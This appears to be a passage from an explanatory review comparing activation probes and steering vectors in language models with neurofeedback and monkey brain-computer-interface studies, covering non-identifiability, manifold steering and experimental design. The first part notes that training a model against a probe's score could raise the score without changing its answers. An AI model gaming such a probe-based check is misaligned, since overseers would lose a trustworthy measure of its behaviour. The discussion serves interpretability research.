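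Researchers can measure a language model's activations exactly, but the features that matter most to a probe may not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into many separate features. They then ranked the features by how much they mattered to the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answers depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

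Removing features that ranked highly on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's score. If researchers rewarded a model for a high score on this probe, the score could therefore rise with little effect on its answers.

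A probe can also detect something that occurs too late to cause the behaviour. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a reasoning question correctly. The models got most questions of one type right and almost all questions of another type wrong. The probes may therefore have detected which answer the model was about to give, rather than the reasoning behind it.

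### Is a pattern the system uses enough to produce the behaviour?

A model may use a pattern of activity that cannot produce the behaviour by itself. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) identified a place in a model where activity affected its behaviour on a causal reasoning task. Steering there had a measurable effect that grew with strength, but it never produced the desired behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a related failure in two models that answered medical exam questions. The researchers could detect errors from the activations, but adding a fixed vector did not correct them.

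Conversely, steering can succeed even when the vector is not the model's own representation of the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output.

The earlier rudeness example shows why. Suppose the model's preference for a rude word over a polite one equals its first activation minus its second. The rudeness vector (3, −2, 0) raises this preference by 5. So do (5, 0, 0) and (0, −5, 0), which are perpendicular to each other. Someone who saw only the model's choice of words could not tell which of the three vectors the researchers had added.

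For small steering strengths, the general version is

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the list of output logits without steering, o is the list with steering, and J is a table of how much each logit changes when each activation rises by one unit. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the example, J is (1, −1, 0), and one such v₀ is (2, 2, 0).

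The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The logits change in proportion to the steering strength, which is only approximately true and becomes less accurate for strong steering.
- Researchers can observe and change activations at only one layer, and have no other way to rule out candidate vectors.
- At least one direction has no effect on the output. This is not guaranteed, because a model typically has about 50,000 logits and only 2,000 to 8,000 activations per layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the output responds very little to many directions.
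- The same direction has no effect for every prompt. J changes with the prompt, so a direction that makes no difference to one answer may affect another. The proof treats the directions without an effect as if they were the same for all prompts.

Their experiments provide weaker support than the proof might suggest. They steered two models towards five traits, then did so again with a random perpendicular vector added to each steering vector. The trait scores barely changed (average d of 0.12 and 0.13). But each random vector was only one unit long, which may be tiny compared with the steering vector.

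A random vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did. A direction with no effect would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further. This is expected because replacing a vector with an unrelated one of the same length makes a change about 1.4 times as large as adding either vector alone.

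Still, Braun and colleagues' comparison of prompt types supports the weaker claim that quite different vectors can have similar average effects. Researchers can sometimes tell such vectors apart by comparing results on individual questions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional", meaning that steering can work even if nobody knows which representation is responsible. This may not matter to someone who only wants a politer model, but it matters for the argument from brains to models, which depends on inducing the right representation. Making a model politer does not prove that researchers have induced that representation.

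### What monkeys can learn to produce

Brains produce some patterns of activity more easily than others. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85 to 91 signals from electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys. A computer converted the signals into cursor movements, and the monkeys had to move the cursor to one of eight targets.

Neurons influence one another, so their activity does not vary freely. Each day, the researchers identified ten dimensions that captured most of the neurons' shared variation, and called this space the "intrinsic manifold". They then changed the rule that converted neural activity into cursor movement. Suppose two neurons normally become active together. Under a rule within the manifold, activity in both might move the cursor left instead of right. Under a rule outside the manifold, the cursor might move only when one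 neuron became more active and the other less.

The monkeys had 400 to 600 attempts at each new rule. They regained good control in the 42 sessions with rules inside the natural range, but control remained poor in the 54 sessions with rules outside it. After sessions with rules inside the range, they also had brief trouble with the original rule, a sign that they had learned something new. Sadtler and colleagues ensured that the two kinds of rule were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes from individual neurons.

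Only two monkeys took part, and they had a few hours with each rule. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that monkeys might learn patterns outside the range over several days. The result supports the idea that people can learn a neurofeedback target that comes from their own natural brain activity. It does not show that people find the intended pattern, because other natural patterns may earn the same score.

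### Why unusual activations cause trouble in a model

Steering a model beyond its usual activations probably fails for a different reason. The monkeys had to produce the pattern using their existing neural connections, but an operator can write any pattern into a model, so problems arise only when later layers process it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The researchers moved the activations from one day to another, either along the loop or in a straight line across its middle. When they followed the loop from Tuesday to Friday, the model's answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday. When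 they used straight lines, the answers jumped between days that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

The model's predictions stayed about 2.8 times closer to normal when the researchers followed the curve, across questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a task with distributions of numbers.

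This is good evidence that unusual activations can cause unusual output. It also suggests that too much strength is not the only cause of failure, because both routes began and ended at normal activations, and the straight one went wrong in the middle. But Wurgaft and colleagues did not test character traits, so their results don't show whether politeness and rudeness lie on a curve, or whether following it would make steering more reliable.

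Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered activations almost never exactly match those that any prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of word fragments, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another. But this is true of small pushes as well as large ones, so it cannot explain why moderate steering often works and strong steering damages the text. Explaining that requires knowing how far the steered activations are from normal ones and how later layers respond.

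Steering may also fail for reasons other than distance. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a small change to the steering vector had an especially large effect on behaviour. Steering along these directions moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. A vector that partly points in such a direction could therefore backfire without being very strong. Braun suggests that steering may also fail because the strength needed varies so much between prompts that one setting is too weak for some and too strong for others.

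The monkey experiment is more similar to experiments in which models receive feedback on their own activations, because these models also have to produce the pattern themselves. Li and colleagues' models could control common directions of variation better than rare ones, but they may have done so by choosing different words. Repeating that comparison with a fixed sentence would show whether natural patterns are easier for models to produce, as they are for monkeys.

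### Is a response on one test a trait?

The name of a target is often broader than what the test measures. The neurofeedback experiment on confidence measured it as a rating from 1 to 4 after a judgement about moving dots. To test whether a model was "resourceful", Zeng and colleagues asked it to write what it would do in situations such as a teammate stopping work shortly before a deadline. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss, scored all the answers, including its own. This measures whether the model can describe a resourceful plan, but not whether it would carry one out.

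Adding more questions of the same kind makes the score more precise without making it a better measure of the trait. To support the broader claim, researchers need tests that differ in format and setting but should all depend on the trait. A patient model, for example, should explain a sum again to a confused child, wait for a slow program to finish, and stay polite to a customer who keeps changing an order. If all three behaviours change, and results on tests of unrelated traits do not, "patience" is a reasonable name for what the researchers changed.

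### Lessons for experiments, and predictions that do not transfer

The human experiments are most useful as models of good design. Suppose researchers want to make a model more patient by training its weights with a probe's score as the reward. They could adapt several precautions:

- Train a second copy towards impatience, with the same prompts and amount of training. As in the face experiment, effects common to both procedures should then appear in both copies.
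- Choose the target trait at random from two candidates, and measure both. The judge should not know which trait was the target.
- Check the activations with a new probe built from different examples, since the original score can rise without the intended representation.
- Test other traits and general abilities too, because the training may affect more than the target.
- Retest later, without any vector and in new conversations. Weights do not change merely because time passes, so the equivalent of a delayed human retest is to train the model on something unrelated and then test it again.
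- Repeat the experiment in several unrelated models.

The numbers from the human experiments do not transfer to language models. The three to five months that the colour association lasted cannot be used to estimate how long a model's trait will last, because a model's weights can stay the same for years or change in an afternoon of further training. The fear experiments are also no basis for predicting that adding a "spider" vector will make a model less wary of spiders, since those experiments paired the brain pattern with money and relied on the brain's ability to learn from that pairing.

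Failures in the brain experiments, such as the weak results of the phobia trial, are also no reason to expect steering to fail in language models. Many people never learn to raise their neurofeedback scores, but an operator can add a vector to a model without the model having to learn anything.
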